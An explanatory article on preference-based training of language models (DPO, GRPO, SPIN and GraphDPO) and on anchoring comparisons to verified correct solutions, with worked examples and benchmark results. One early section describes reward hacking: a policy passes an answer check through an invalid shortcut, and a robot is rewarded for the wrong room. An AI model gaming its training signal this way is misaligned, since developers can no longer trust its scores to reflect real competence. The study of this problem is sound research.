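# Anchoring preference-based training to verified correct solutions

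## What does preference-based training learn from, and what does it lack?

Preference-based training is a family of methods that improve a language model using comparisons between answers. A person or program picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Developers usually apply it after the model has learned from a large body of text and been trained to imitate example answers. Each comparison records which answer is better, but not whether either is correct. One way to address this is anchoring, which adds a solution known to be correct to the comparisons and ranks it above the model's wrong answers or above all of its answers.

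Comparisons caught on because they are easier to collect than good answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to imitate. In their running example, one model, asked who the president of South Africa was, answered Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that its information might be out of date. The rater preferred GPT-4's reply, but the stored label does not show whether the rater chose it for the name or for the warning.

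That loss of information hardly matters for tone, but it does matter in mathematics and programming, where the better of two answers can still be plainly wrong.

### Four answers to one problem

Suppose the prompt is "Write 16/64 in lowest terms", and the correct answer is 1/4. The policy is the language model being trained. Given a prompt x, it assigns each possible text y a probability π(y|x). A rollout is an answer sampled from the policy during training, and K is the number of rollouts per prompt, which is 4 in this example.

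| Rollout | Working | Final answer | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Divides 16 and 64 by 16 | 1/4 | Pass |
| B | Strikes out the digit 6 in both numbers | 1/4 | Pass |
| C | Divides both by 16, but takes 64 ÷ 16 to be 5 | 1/5 | Fail |
| D | Subtracts 16 from both numbers | 0 | Fail |

The last column comes from a verifier, the check that labels an answer. *Know What You Know* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common form for mathematics, in which a program extracts the final answer from the text and compares it with the known one, ignoring the steps in between. For code, the verifier runs the program. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero on rules of this sort, using answer matching and code execution for accuracy and a further rule for format.

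Rollout B passes by luck, because striking out a shared digit is not a valid operation and fails on almost any other fraction. A policy that learned many such tricks could do well on the check while getting no better at arithmetic. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what its designers wanted to measure. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave what they describe as the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. In one of their examples, an owner values three clean rooms equally but rewards a robot only for cleaning the attic. The robot then gets more reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although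 the owner would prefer the two.

That standard is strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, so any useful verifier is hackable in principle. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead says hacking has happened when the optimised policy has a lower true reward than some base policy. Rollout B is a small hack in the everyday sense, but under this definition, with the untrained model as the base, there would be hacking only if training made the policy worse at fractions.

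### From comparisons to a loss

To train on comparisons one needs an assumption about how they arise, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden quality, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a judge preferring answer a to answer b is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves each predicted preference unchanged. This is why Liu, Shi and Sun stress that pairwise data can identify only reward differences. Collecting more comparisons cannot determine the reward at which correct answers begin.

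In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons. They then train the policy to maximize the reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from a reference policy, which is a frozen copy of the model normally taken just before this stage. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was fitted on, and because the policy may otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

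Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the penalised problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes each probability under the reference policy, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and divides by a constant Z(x) so that the results add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x),

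where π_ref is the reference policy. Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Since Bradley–Terry uses only differences between answers to the same prompt, the Z term cancels, and what remains is the score of an answer:

s(y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

The score is zero when the policy and the reference policy give the answer the same probability, positive when the policy has come to favour it, and negative when the policy has moved away from it. For a pair in which y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, the DPO loss is

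L = −log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)).

With β = 0.5 and a pair in which A is preferred to C, both scores start at zero and the loss starts at log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of C, the scores become +0.35 and −0.35, σ of their difference is two thirds, and the loss falls to about 0.41. The loss would be just as low if A dropped to a quarter of its original probability and C to a sixteenth. A falling loss therefore does not guarantee that the policy writes the correct answer more often, even when the preferred answer is correct.

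Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue. None of these tasks has an answer key, so a loss that depends only on differences between responses suits them well.

### What several rollouts add

K answers to a prompt contain K(K−1)/2 pairs. A right-or-wrong verifier sorts the answers into two classes and leaves those within a class tied. If A and B are correct and C and D are wrong, four of the six pairs have an order and two do not. Unit tests give finer grades. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programming prompt with eight answers: two passed every test, three passed 60 per cent and three passed none. Grouping the answers by pass rate yields three ranked classes with 21 ordered pairs, and the seven tied pairs are dropped. Programs that pass different tests at the same rate also go in one class, since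 the pass rate gives no reason to prefer either. The paper's method, GraphDPO, builds a preference graph from these classes, with an arrow from each answer to every answer ranked below it, and computes its loss on that graph.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does without pairs. It came from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, and it turns the reward r_i of each rollout into an advantage:

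A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one, applying the same advantage to every token in an answer. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question and scored them with a learned reward model. Many later versions use a verifier instead. For example, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets the reward to 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the known one and to 0 otherwise. Under that rule, rollouts A and B each earn 1, and C and D each earn 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so A and B get an advantage of +1 and C and D get −1. If B had also failed, A would get +1.73 and the others would each get −0.58.

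So a correct answer gets more credit when it is rare in its group, partly because of the division by the standard deviation. Not everyone wants this division. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it favours questions on which the answers vary little in correctness. But removing it gives less weight to questions with only a few correct answers among many wrong ones, and the model may learn most from those questions.

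### Where the signal fails

DPO and GRPO both learn about correctness only by comparing answers within a group. If the group has no correct answer, the result depends on who labels the answers.

Suppose the policy has produced only C and D. A human judge may prefer C, which makes one slip in a sound method, to D, which makes no sense. The pair (C, D) then enters the DPO loss just as (A, C) would, and training favours C's wrong answer, 1/5. The pair is still useful because most of C is worth learning. But nothing in the data distinguishes it from a pair whose preferred solution is correct, and training can keep moving the policy from one wrong answer to another as long as the judge prefers the new one.

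A verifier never makes that mistake, because it fails both C and D. But it then provides no training signal. DPO has no pair to train on, the preference graph has no arrows, and in GRPO every reward equals the mean, so in practice each advantage is set to zero. Zhao and colleagues call this advantage collapse. It also occurs when every rollout passes, but then the policy has little left to learn from the prompt. The collapse matters more when every rollout fails, and *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this case as a critical difficulty on hard questions. DAPO, a well-known variant of GRPO, filters such prompts out, which saves computation but excludes the hardest problems from training.

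Some remedies need no outside solution. Zhao and colleagues give every answer in an all-wrong group an advantage of −1, scaled down where the policy had low confidence. They are wary of using known answers to produce corrected rollouts, partly because a weak policy may then reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning. Their approach restores a training signal, but it can only lower the probability of what the policy generated, without providing a correct answer to learn from.

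### What an anchor is, and where it can stand

A verified solution is a full worked answer that the check in use accepts, usually written by a person or a stronger model. An anchor is a verified solution placed in the comparison data above the rollouts that training treats as worse. For the fraction, the anchor might be a textbook solution T: the greatest common divisor of 16 and 64 is 16, 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4, so the answer is 1/4. Adding T to the group of C and D gives two comparisons, T above C and T above D, however a judge ranks C against D. T ensures that a correct text is at the top of the ranking, but it does not give the loss an absolute scale, because the loss still depends only on differences.

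"Anchoring" has a second meaning in this literature. *ADPO* (Anchored Direct Preference Optimization; Wang, 2025) ties each answer's score to a reference policy so that training stays close to that policy. It uses no verified solutions.

The placement of T has little effect on the ranking when every rollout is wrong. It matters once the policy gets some answers right, as in the full set A to D.

The simplest arrangement is to rank the reference solution T above every rollout, including correct ones, so that nobody has to check the rollouts. But A is as correct as T, and training now makes A less likely relative to T only because the textbook words the solution differently. The policy therefore partly learns to imitate the reference text. Ranking T above B is justified because B's working is faulty, and a final-answer check could not have produced that ranking.

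Another option is to rank T above only the rollouts that the verifier rejects. T is then preferred to C and D but isn't compared with A or B, so a correct answer worded differently from T isn't penalized, but neither is B. This arrangement needs a verdict on every rollout. If all of them pass, T has nothing ranked below it and drops out of the loss.

GRPO-type methods can also add T to the group as another correct answer, with a reward of 1 that counts towards the average. Three of the five answers are then correct, so the mean reward rises to 0.6. The advantage of A and B falls from +1 to +0.82, and that of C and D falls from −1 to −1.22. Adding T therefore weakens the push towards A, even though T isn't ranked above A. A preference graph has no such side effect on the ranking. If T is tied with A and B, the only new comparisons are T over C and T over D, the same ones that come from placing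 T above the rejected rollouts.

In Liu and colleagues' implementation of GraphDPO, the same verifier scores the verified solution and the rollouts together, so the solution ties with any rollout that earns full marks and outranks only those with a lower score. Their description could confuse readers on this point, because they call the solution a dominant node and their overview presents it as a global anchor, which suggests that it ranks above every rollout.

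## How is a verified solution used in preference pairs?

The simplest way to use a verified solution is to build one preference pair for the DPO loss. The solution is the preferred, or "chosen", answer y⁺, and one of the policy's own rollouts is the "rejected" answer y⁻. For the fraction problem, the pair could be the textbook solution T as y⁺ and rollout C as y⁻.

### Demonstrations ranked above an agent's play

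This idea is older than DPO. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine video games without access to the game score, using a reward model fitted to comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long. In some experiments, they automatically paired each clip selected from the agent's first attempts with a random clip from recordings of human play, and labelled the human clip as better. Each request to the annotator involves two agent clips, so the 500 initial requests in the fullest schedule gave 1,000 extra labels that took no annotator time.

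Ibarz and colleagues applied this rule only to the agent's initial play, which was prudent because an agent can become better than the human demonstrator. In the game Enduro the human player was fairly weak, and adding demonstrations made the results worse. In Private Eye, by contrast, learning from preferences seriously hurt performance unless the demonstrations also supplied labels. The demonstrations weren't verified solutions, though, because nobody checked that a given clip showed better play than the agent's clip it was paired with.

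### SPIN, step by step

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, brought the same ranking to language models. Their method, SPIN, starts from a model that has already learned to imitate a set of example answers, and it uses that set again. Each round has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The current policy writes an answer to each prompt in the set.
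2. **Pair.** The example answer becomes the chosen one and the policy's answer becomes the rejected one, without any check on either.
3. **Update.** Training minimises −log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)) over these pairs. The reference policy is the policy from the start of the round.
4. **Resample.** The updated policy becomes the new reference policy and writes fresh answers for the next round.

SPIN's loss has the same form as DPO's, but DPO normally keeps one reference policy throughout, while SPIN replaces it at the start of each round, which resets every score to zero. Chen and colleagues derived this loss from a game between two copies of the model, in which one is trained to distinguish example answers from generated ones and the other to generate answers that pass as examples.

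SPIN raised the average score of Zephyr-7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters, from 58.14 to 63.16 over six benchmarks. The training used 50,000 prompts from the dialogue collection UltraChat200k. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32, and later gains were smaller. Training longer on the first round's pairs didn't match the second round, so the fresh samples seem to matter.

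Chen and colleagues describe the chosen answers as human, but they also report that UltraChat's dialogues were produced with OpenAI's models. One of their example prompts is a question about which form of transport is most popular with commuters in Southampton. The chosen answer suggests buses, with a caveat about lacking current data, while the rejected answer gives exact shares, including 55 per cent for cars. After one round of training, the policy no longer gives percentages. That may well be an improvement, since the figures were probably invented, but nobody established whether buses or cars was right. SPIN ranks answers by their origin, so the chosen answer is a verified solution only if someone has verified the whole example set beforehand.

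### Where SPIN stops

Chen and colleagues prove that a policy matching the data distribution is already at the minimum of the SPIN loss. Matching means giving each answer the same probability as it has in the data. They also prove that, for a policy that does not match, some value of β exists at which it is not at the minimum. From this they conclude that training stops only when the policy matches its data. For the ideal result of one round they derive

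π_new(y|x) ∝ π_old(y|x) · (p_data(y|x) / π_old(y|x))^(1/β),

where p_data is the distribution of example answers. Broadly, an answer gains probability if the policy writes it less often than the data would, and loses probability if the policy writes it more often. Correctness does not appear in the formula.

Suppose that 80 per cent of textbooks solve the fraction problem as T does and 20 per cent as rollout A does. The policy prefers A's method and sometimes makes C's mistake. The formula then gives these probabilities:

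| Answer | Correct? | Share in the data | Policy at the start | After one round, β = 2 | Where training stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | Yes | 80% | 10% | 45% | 80% |
| A | Yes | 20% | 60% | 55% | 20% |
| C | No | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

Imitating a verified set isn't bad in itself, since the share of correct answers rises from 70 to 100 per cent. But A loses two thirds of its probability even though it was already correct. Most datasets hold only one solution per prompt, and if that solution is T, the ideal policy never writes A. Imitation would also preserve any errors in the data, and Chen and colleagues accept that a fixed set of examples limits how well the model can perform.

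Ordinary imitation training, which raises the probability of the example answers, has the same ideal end point as SPIN. If SPIN does better, the reason must be how it uses limited data to approach that end point.

One correction is to check the rollouts and reject only the wrong ones. *LOOKALIKE* (Parikh, Scarlatos et al., 2025) does something close to this on an unusual task, writing the wrong options for multiple-choice mathematics questions. Given "130% of 40" and a pupil who adds the two numbers, the model should produce 170. The method rejects the model's output only when it differs from the option that a teacher wrote. It reached an exact-match rate of 51.56 per cent, against 44.76 per cent for imitation alone. A comparison run that used the teachers' other options for the same question as rejected answers reached 51.44 per cent. In this case, the model's own mistakes were hardly better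 as rejected answers than the teachers' other options.

### A wider margin, a less likely solution

The main defect of these pairs is that the loss depends only on the margin between two scores, and checking the rollouts doesn't remove it. The table below shows four possible states of training on the pair (T, C), with β = 1 so that each score is a log-ratio.

| State | Score of T | Score of C | Margin | Pair loss | Probability of T, relative to the start |
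|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1 |
| P | +1 | −1 | 2 | 0.13 | 2.7 |
| Q | −1 | −3 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| R | −4 | −8 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

P and Q have the same loss, although T has become more likely in P and less likely in Q. R has the lowest loss, but in R the policy writes T about one-fiftieth as often as before training. The probability taken from T and C must go to other answers. Some of it may go to A, but it may equally go to a wrong answer that isn't in any pair.

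Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, give a reason why training might move towards Q or R. Correct and wrong solutions to a mathematics problem share many steps, so lowering the probability of the wrong one also lowers the probability of text that the correct one needs. For instance, T and C both divide 16 by 16 and first differ at 64 ÷ 16. The researchers found that updates from preferred and rejected answers opposed each other much more strongly in competition mathematics than in film reviews and chat data, and that the updates from wrong solutions were consistently larger. When they trained with a simple method meant to make correct solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely, the probabilities of both fell. Accuracy then dropped clearly at around 14,000 training steps. Their correct solutions came from the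 model itself. A textbook solution in different words might share fewer tokens with the rollouts, which should weaken this effect.

The same fall occurs in SPIN. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the margin widened during the first round only because the chosen answers' scores fell more slowly than the rejected answers' scores. *IRIS* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from a different group, reports the same pattern.

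Even when the chosen answer's score rises, the policy can still be more likely to write the rejected answer, because a score measures how much an answer's probability has changed since the start of the round, not how likely the answer is now. If the chosen answer starts with a probability of one in a million and the rejected answer with one in a hundred, the first can gain tenfold and the second can lose tenfold, and the policy will still write the rejected answer a hundred times as often. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, found that under SPIN the chosen answer had a higher score but a lower probability than the rejected answer in nearly half of the training examples.

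### Three revisions of SPIN

SPACE replaces the margin with two separate terms. With one rollout per chosen answer, its loss is

L = −log σ(r(T)) − log σ(−r(C)),

where r is the log-ratio without β. T's term falls only when T gains probability, and C's only when C loses it. In the example, this loss is 1.39 at the start, 0.63 in state P, 1.36 in Q and 4.02 in R. So Q is barely better than no training and R is much worse.

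Wang and colleagues report that the scores of the chosen answers rose under this loss. On Mistral-7B, SPACE raised the average over ten benchmarks from 48.42 to 52.43 in five rounds, while SPIN peaked at 49.33 in the third round and ended at 48.57. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, SPACE reached 46.02, while SPIN ended at 34.70, below the 37.68 the model scored before this training.

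Their main explanation for SPIN's decline is that the training signal disappears, rather than that the chosen answers' scores fall. When a rollout becomes identical to the chosen answer, the margin is zero whatever the policy does, so the loss is constant and any policy minimises it. This is true of identical texts, but two long answers are seldom identical. If the policy matches the data only in distribution, most pairs still contain two different texts, and because the logistic loss is convex, moving away from the match raises the expected loss. The signal near the match may still be too weak to keep noise from driving training. They measured the fall in the chosen answers' scores directly, so that finding doesn't depend on this argument.

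T-SPIN, the method in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, has the same lead author. It adds a third answer y₀, which the initial policy wrote before any self-play, and ranks the latest rollout y′ above it. It also drops the reference policy and uses plain log-probabilities:

L = −log σ(log π(T) − log π(y′)) − 0.1 · log σ(log π(y′) − log π(y₀)).

The second term is switched off in the first round, because y′ and y₀ come from the same policy, and has a default weight of 0.1 after that. In later rounds, the second pair still provides a signal when the rollouts have almost caught up with the chosen answers. Wang and colleagues call y₀ an anchor, although it ranks lowest and is unverified. The second pair isn't checked either, so if the initial policy solved a problem and the later one gets it wrong, T-SPIN trains the model to prefer the wrong answer.

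Both terms are still differences, so all three probabilities could fall together. The paper shows that the chosen answers remained more probable than the rollouts, but they may not have become more probable than before.

With 50,000 examples, T-SPIN raised Zephyr-7B's average on ten benchmarks from 38.56 to 43.47. Imitation training on all 200,000 examples gave 42.01. About four fifths of T-SPIN's lead comes from one benchmark, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. On GSM8K, imitation training scored higher, 42.25 to 40.67.

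IRIS keeps separate terms for chosen and rejected answers, as SPACE does, but gives some examples more weight than others. A chosen answer gets a weight proportional to e^((α−1)r), and a rejected answer (a rollout) gets one proportional to e^(αr). When α is above 1, training therefore concentrates on chosen answers that have already gained probability and on rollouts whose probability has risen when it should have fallen. The method sets α from the current gap between chosen and rejected answers, so the weighting becomes more even as the gap closes. This adjustment accounts for part of the gain, since the adaptive version reached 44.57 and the best fixed α that Liao and colleagues tried reached 43.14.

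They also ran the earlier methods on Zephyr-7B under the same conditions. For each self-play method the table gives the round with the best average, which was the third for SPIN and the fifth for the others:

| Training | Example answers used | Average of ten benchmarks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.35 | 25.73 |
| Imitation | 200,000 | 41.99 | 41.06 |
| SPIN | 50,000 | 41.17 | 36.85 |
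| SPACE | 50,000 | 42.40 | 41.82 |
| T-SPIN | 50,000 | 43.56 | 40.40 |
| IRIS | 50,000 | 44.57 | 42.21 |

Liao and colleagues write that every self-play method beat imitation, but by their own figures SPIN did not. The three revisions clearly improve on SPIN, and on GSM8K they score about the same as imitation while using a quarter of the examples. All these runs took their chosen answers from UltraChat, so they are evidence about the form of the loss, and only indirectly about the effect of verified solutions.

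### Why a certain preference has no finite target

A verified solution makes the margin problem worse because it should beat a wrong answer every time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference that holds with probability p corresponds to a score gap of log(p / (1 − p)) between the two answers. The gap should be 2.2 for a preference that holds 90 per cent of the time, 4.6 at 99 per cent and 6.9 at 99.9 per cent. At 100 per cent, no finite gap is large enough, because the logistic function reaches 1 only at infinity.

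Widening the gap between T's score and C's score always lowers the pair loss, however large the gap already is. T's score can only rise to −β log π_ref(T), which it reaches when the policy writes T every time. The gap can therefore go to infinity only if the probability of C goes to zero, and that can happen with T at almost any probability. A larger β doesn't help. It reduces the change in log-ratio needed for a given gap, but the ideal gap is infinite for every β. As a result, β no longer determines where training on this pair should end, although it was meant to keep the policy near the reference policy.

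SPIN's formula has the same feature. C vanished in a single ideal round because it never occurred in the data. If textbooks occasionally contained C's mistake, the preference for the data over C would be less than certain and the target would be finite. A cleaner set of solutions gives a more extreme target. Liao and colleagues cite a finding from work on another successor, SPIF, that SPIN's implicit reward can grow without bound. In practice, SPIN trains for only two epochs per round and then resets the reference policy, so it stops well short of the ideal.

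Ibarz and colleagues also used all-or-nothing labels, except for ties. They regularised their reward model in several ways and periodically rescaled its output to a fixed spread. DPO has no separate reward model to rescale, so when a text's score falls without limit, the policy stops producing that text.

### Adding a likelihood term

A direct remedy for the falling probability of T is to add that probability to the loss:

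L = −log σ(s(T) − s(C)) − w · log π(T|x),

where w is a positive weight. The second term is the ordinary imitation loss on the chosen solution. With w = 0.2, and leaving out a constant that depends only on the reference policy, the loss in the example is 0.69 at the start, −0.07 in state P, 0.33 in Q and 0.82 in R. P is now better than Q, and R is worse than no training at all.

The added likelihood term also keeps raising T's probability when the pair loss has almost no effect left. At a margin of 2, the pair loss's gradient on log π(T) is about a quarter of its initial size, while the likelihood term's gradient stays at w. The ideal gap is still infinite because the probability of C still heads towards zero, but the loss now penalizes the policy if T's probability falls too. The added term also pulls the policy more strongly towards T's exact wording, which can be a problem if the model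 assigns that wording a low probability.

Pang and colleagues used such a term in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), a method for reasoning tasks. Later comparisons don't show a consistent benefit. Oh and colleagues trained three models on self-generated solutions and averaged accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks. They also tested DPO-Positive, a related method that penalizes the model when the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference policy.

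| Model | Plain DPO | With Pang and colleagues' likelihood term | DPO-Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 47.85 | 45.30 | 44.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.58 | 45.65 | 47.15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.66 | 29.49 | 25.04 |

The likelihood term made almost no difference on two models and lowered the third's score by about 2.5 points. Oh and colleagues had more success by limiting the updates against wrong solutions. Their method estimates where the policy is heading and scales down an update against a wrong solution before that solution's probability has collapsed. It also uses the estimate to weight the updates from correct solutions. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the method scored 51.77, against 46.26 for the same training without the estimate. Using the estimate only for wrong solutions gave 47.89, while using it only for correct solutions made the model collapse to 18.56.

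Parikh and colleagues trained models to write wrong answer options. Plain DPO scored 47.98 per cent. Adding a likelihood term raised this to 49.60, DPO-Positive raised it to 49.38, and alternating epochs of imitation and DPO raised it to 51.56. They also trained models to describe the pupil's error behind a given wrong option. When the rejected descriptions came from the teachers' other options, the likelihood term lowered the score from 53.96 to 52.44, while alternating by epoch raised it to 57.02. Their explanation is that the imitation loss and the preference loss can pull the model in conflicting directions when both act in the same update.

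## How is a verified solution added to a preference graph?

A preference pair compares the verified solution with only one rollout, even if training has sampled eight. GraphDPO ranks the solution together with the whole group of rollouts. Liu and colleagues built it from an open-source implementation of SPIN, replacing the chosen and rejected pair with a graph. Unlike SPIN, GraphDPO keeps one reference policy throughout.

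For each prompt, training follows these steps:

1. The current policy writes K answers.
2. The verifier grades every answer as right or wrong or, for programs, by pass rate.
3. The grades sort the answers into ranked classes, and arrows run only from higher classes to lower ones.
4. Each answer with at least one outgoing arrow gets a loss, which falls as its score rises above the scores of the answers below it.
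5. The verified solution, if there is one, gets a loss of the same form, multiplied by the anchor weight λ.
6. The total also includes a term intended to keep the policy near the reference policy.

Training updates the policy on 32 prompts at a time, then samples new rollouts for the next 32. The rollouts therefore always come from a recent version of the policy, while the verified solution comes from another source.

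### The loss for one answer

The dominated set of answer i, written D(i), contains every answer ranked strictly below it. With s_i as the DPO score from before, the loss for answer i is

ℓ_i = −s_i + log(e^(s_i) + Σ e^(s_j)), summing over every j in D(i).

The term ℓ_i is minus the logarithm of the probability that a hypothetical judge would pick i as the best answer from a set made up of i and everything in D(i). The judge picks each answer with a probability proportional to e raised to its score. ℓ_i is low when the judge would almost certainly pick i. This rule for choosing comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from two options to any number.

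The graph loss is the average over the answers that have something below them:

L_graph = (1/m) Σ ℓ_i,

where m is the number of such answers. Answers in the lowest class have no loss of their own, but their scores appear in the losses of the answers above them. If all K answers tie, m is zero and the code skips the prompt. Liu and colleagues also subtract the group's mean score from every score for numerical stability, which leaves the loss unchanged because it depends only on differences.

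With two rollouts, a strict preference for answer 1 and no anchor, only answer 1 has a loss, so m = 1 and

L_graph = −s_1 + log(e^(s_1) + e^(s_2)) = log(1 + e^(s_2 − s_1)) = −log σ(s_1 − s_2).

This is the DPO loss for the pair. The remaining difference is that GraphDPO samples both answers during training, while DPO normally uses stored comparisons.

### Ties

Under the Plackett–Luce model, a judge ranks K answers by picking the best, then the best of those left, and so on. Rafailov and colleagues used this model to derive a version of DPO for full rankings. When every answer has a different grade, GraphDPO's loss equals their loss divided by K − 1, because each answer's dominated set consists of the answers left after the judge picks it.

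However, the model does not allow ties. One solution is to sum the probabilities of all strict rankings that agree with the classes. For classes of two, three and three answers there are 2! × 3! × 3! = 72 such rankings, and the number grows very quickly with class size. *Mult-DPO* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, calls a sum of this kind for unordered sets of items infeasible as a training loss, even for sets of moderate size. Another solution is to break ties arbitrarily. According to Liu and colleagues, methods that need a strict list do this, and training then pushes one correct answer above another for no reason.

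GraphDPO compares each tied answer separately with the answers in lower classes. This takes little computation, and the loss doesn't depend on the order in which the program lists tied answers. But when there are ties, the losses no longer combine into the probability of any ranking, because two tied answers can each be chosen over the same lower answers. Liu and colleagues call their loss a surrogate and do not claim that minimising it would recover the true preferences given enough data.

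### Eight programs from APPS

The table shows the preference graph for the eight programs in Liu and colleagues' example, given earlier. The programs were written for a problem from APPS, a collection of programming problems with unit tests. The last two columns are calculations added here. They give each program's loss at the start of training, when every score is zero, and later, if the scores of the three failing programs have fallen to −2 and the other scores have stayed at zero.

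| Programs | Tests passed | Arrows from each | Loss at the start | Loss later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁, y₂ | 100% | 6, to y₃–y₈ | 1.95 | 1.48 |
| y₃, y₄, y₅ | 60% | 3, to y₆–y₈ | 1.39 | 0.34 |
| y₆, y₇, y₈ | 0% | None | None | None |

The graph has 2 × 6 + 3 × 3 = 21 arrows. At the start, the loss for y₁ is log 7, since y₁ and the six programs below it have equal scores, and the loss for y₃ is log 4. The average over the five programs with a loss is 1.61.

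By the later moment, the average has fallen to 0.80. The 60 per cent programs can improve little because they already beat every program they need to beat. The loss for y₁ is still fairly high because its score is no better than those of y₃, y₄ and y₅. The score of y₂ does not affect the loss for y₁, and the score of y₁ does not affect the loss for y₂.

All programs in a class share the same dominated set, so computing the loss takes only a few sums. At the start, the terms e^(s_j) add up to 3 for the failing programs and to 6 for the failing and 60 per cent programs together. Adding 1 for the program itself gives the 4 and the 7 inside the logarithms. Liu and colleagues show that the computation for the loss then grows in proportion to K. With eight rollouts, though, even a direct loop over the pairs takes negligible time compared with running the model.

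Pass rates are a rough way to rank programs. Suppose a problem has ten tests, and one program passes tests 1 to 6 while another passes tests 7 to 9. The first gets an arrow to the second, although each passes tests that the other fails. The general definition of a preference graph also allows a stricter rule, with an arrow only if one program passes every test the other passes and at least one more. Liu and colleagues tested only ranked classes, so it isn't known whether the stricter rule would work better.

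### Where the verified solution goes

For APPS, the verified solutions are the dataset's human-written programs. For GSM8K and the MATH set of competition problems, Liu and colleagues put the reference solutions between the markers that the model uses to open and close its reasoning.

Suppose the reference program g for the APPS example passes every test. The verifier grades it like any rollout, so it joins y₁ and y₂ in the top class. The graph gains six arrows, one from g to each of y₃ through y₈, for a total of 27. No arrow connects g with y₁ or y₂, and none leads to g.

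The anchor loss has the same form as the loss for any other answer:

L_anchor = −s_g + log(e^(s_g) + Σ e^(s_j)), summing over every j in D(g).

In the example, it also starts at log 7, or 1.95. The losses for the five rollouts stay the same because g is not in any of their dominated sets.

Before GraphDPO, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) used the anchor loss formula in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* to train language models that recommend products or films. The prompt describes a user's past choices, the preferred answer is the title of the item the user chose next, and the rejected answers are titles drawn at random from the other items. They derived the loss by adding up the Plackett–Luce probabilities of every ranking with the preferred item in first place. The loss therefore does not rank the rejected items against each other, and with a single rejected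 item it reduces to DPO. In GraphDPO, the verifier determines which answers are treated as rejected.

The anchor changes the graph most when all the rollouts tie. If all eight programs had failed every test, or all had passed 60 per cent, the graph would have no arrows without g, and g would add eight. If all eight had passed every test, g would add none. Such ties are common. When Liu and colleagues sampled eight programs from the untrained model for each of 400 APPS test problems, all eight fell into a single class on 53 per cent of the problems, so a graph made from those rollouts alone would have had no arrows.

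The loss for a prompt is the sum of three terms:

L = L_graph + λ · L_anchor + λ_KL · L_KL.

The weights λ and λ_KL both change during training. Without a verified solution, the middle term drops out.

### The term for staying near the reference policy

The last term is the average, over the K rollouts, of

(1/T_i) · log(π(y_i|x) / π_ref(y_i|x)),

where T_i is the number of tokens in rollout i. Its weight rises at first and then falls to zero by the end of training. Liu and colleagues argue that, because the rollouts come from the current policy, this average estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match, so they conclude that minimising the term penalises drift.

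But following the gradient of a divergence estimate may not reduce the divergence. The reference policy is frozen, so π_ref contributes nothing to the gradient of this formula. That leaves only the gradient of the rollouts' own log-probabilities, which would be the same for any reference model. If the training code differentiates the formula as written, the term cannot pull the policy back towards the reference policy.

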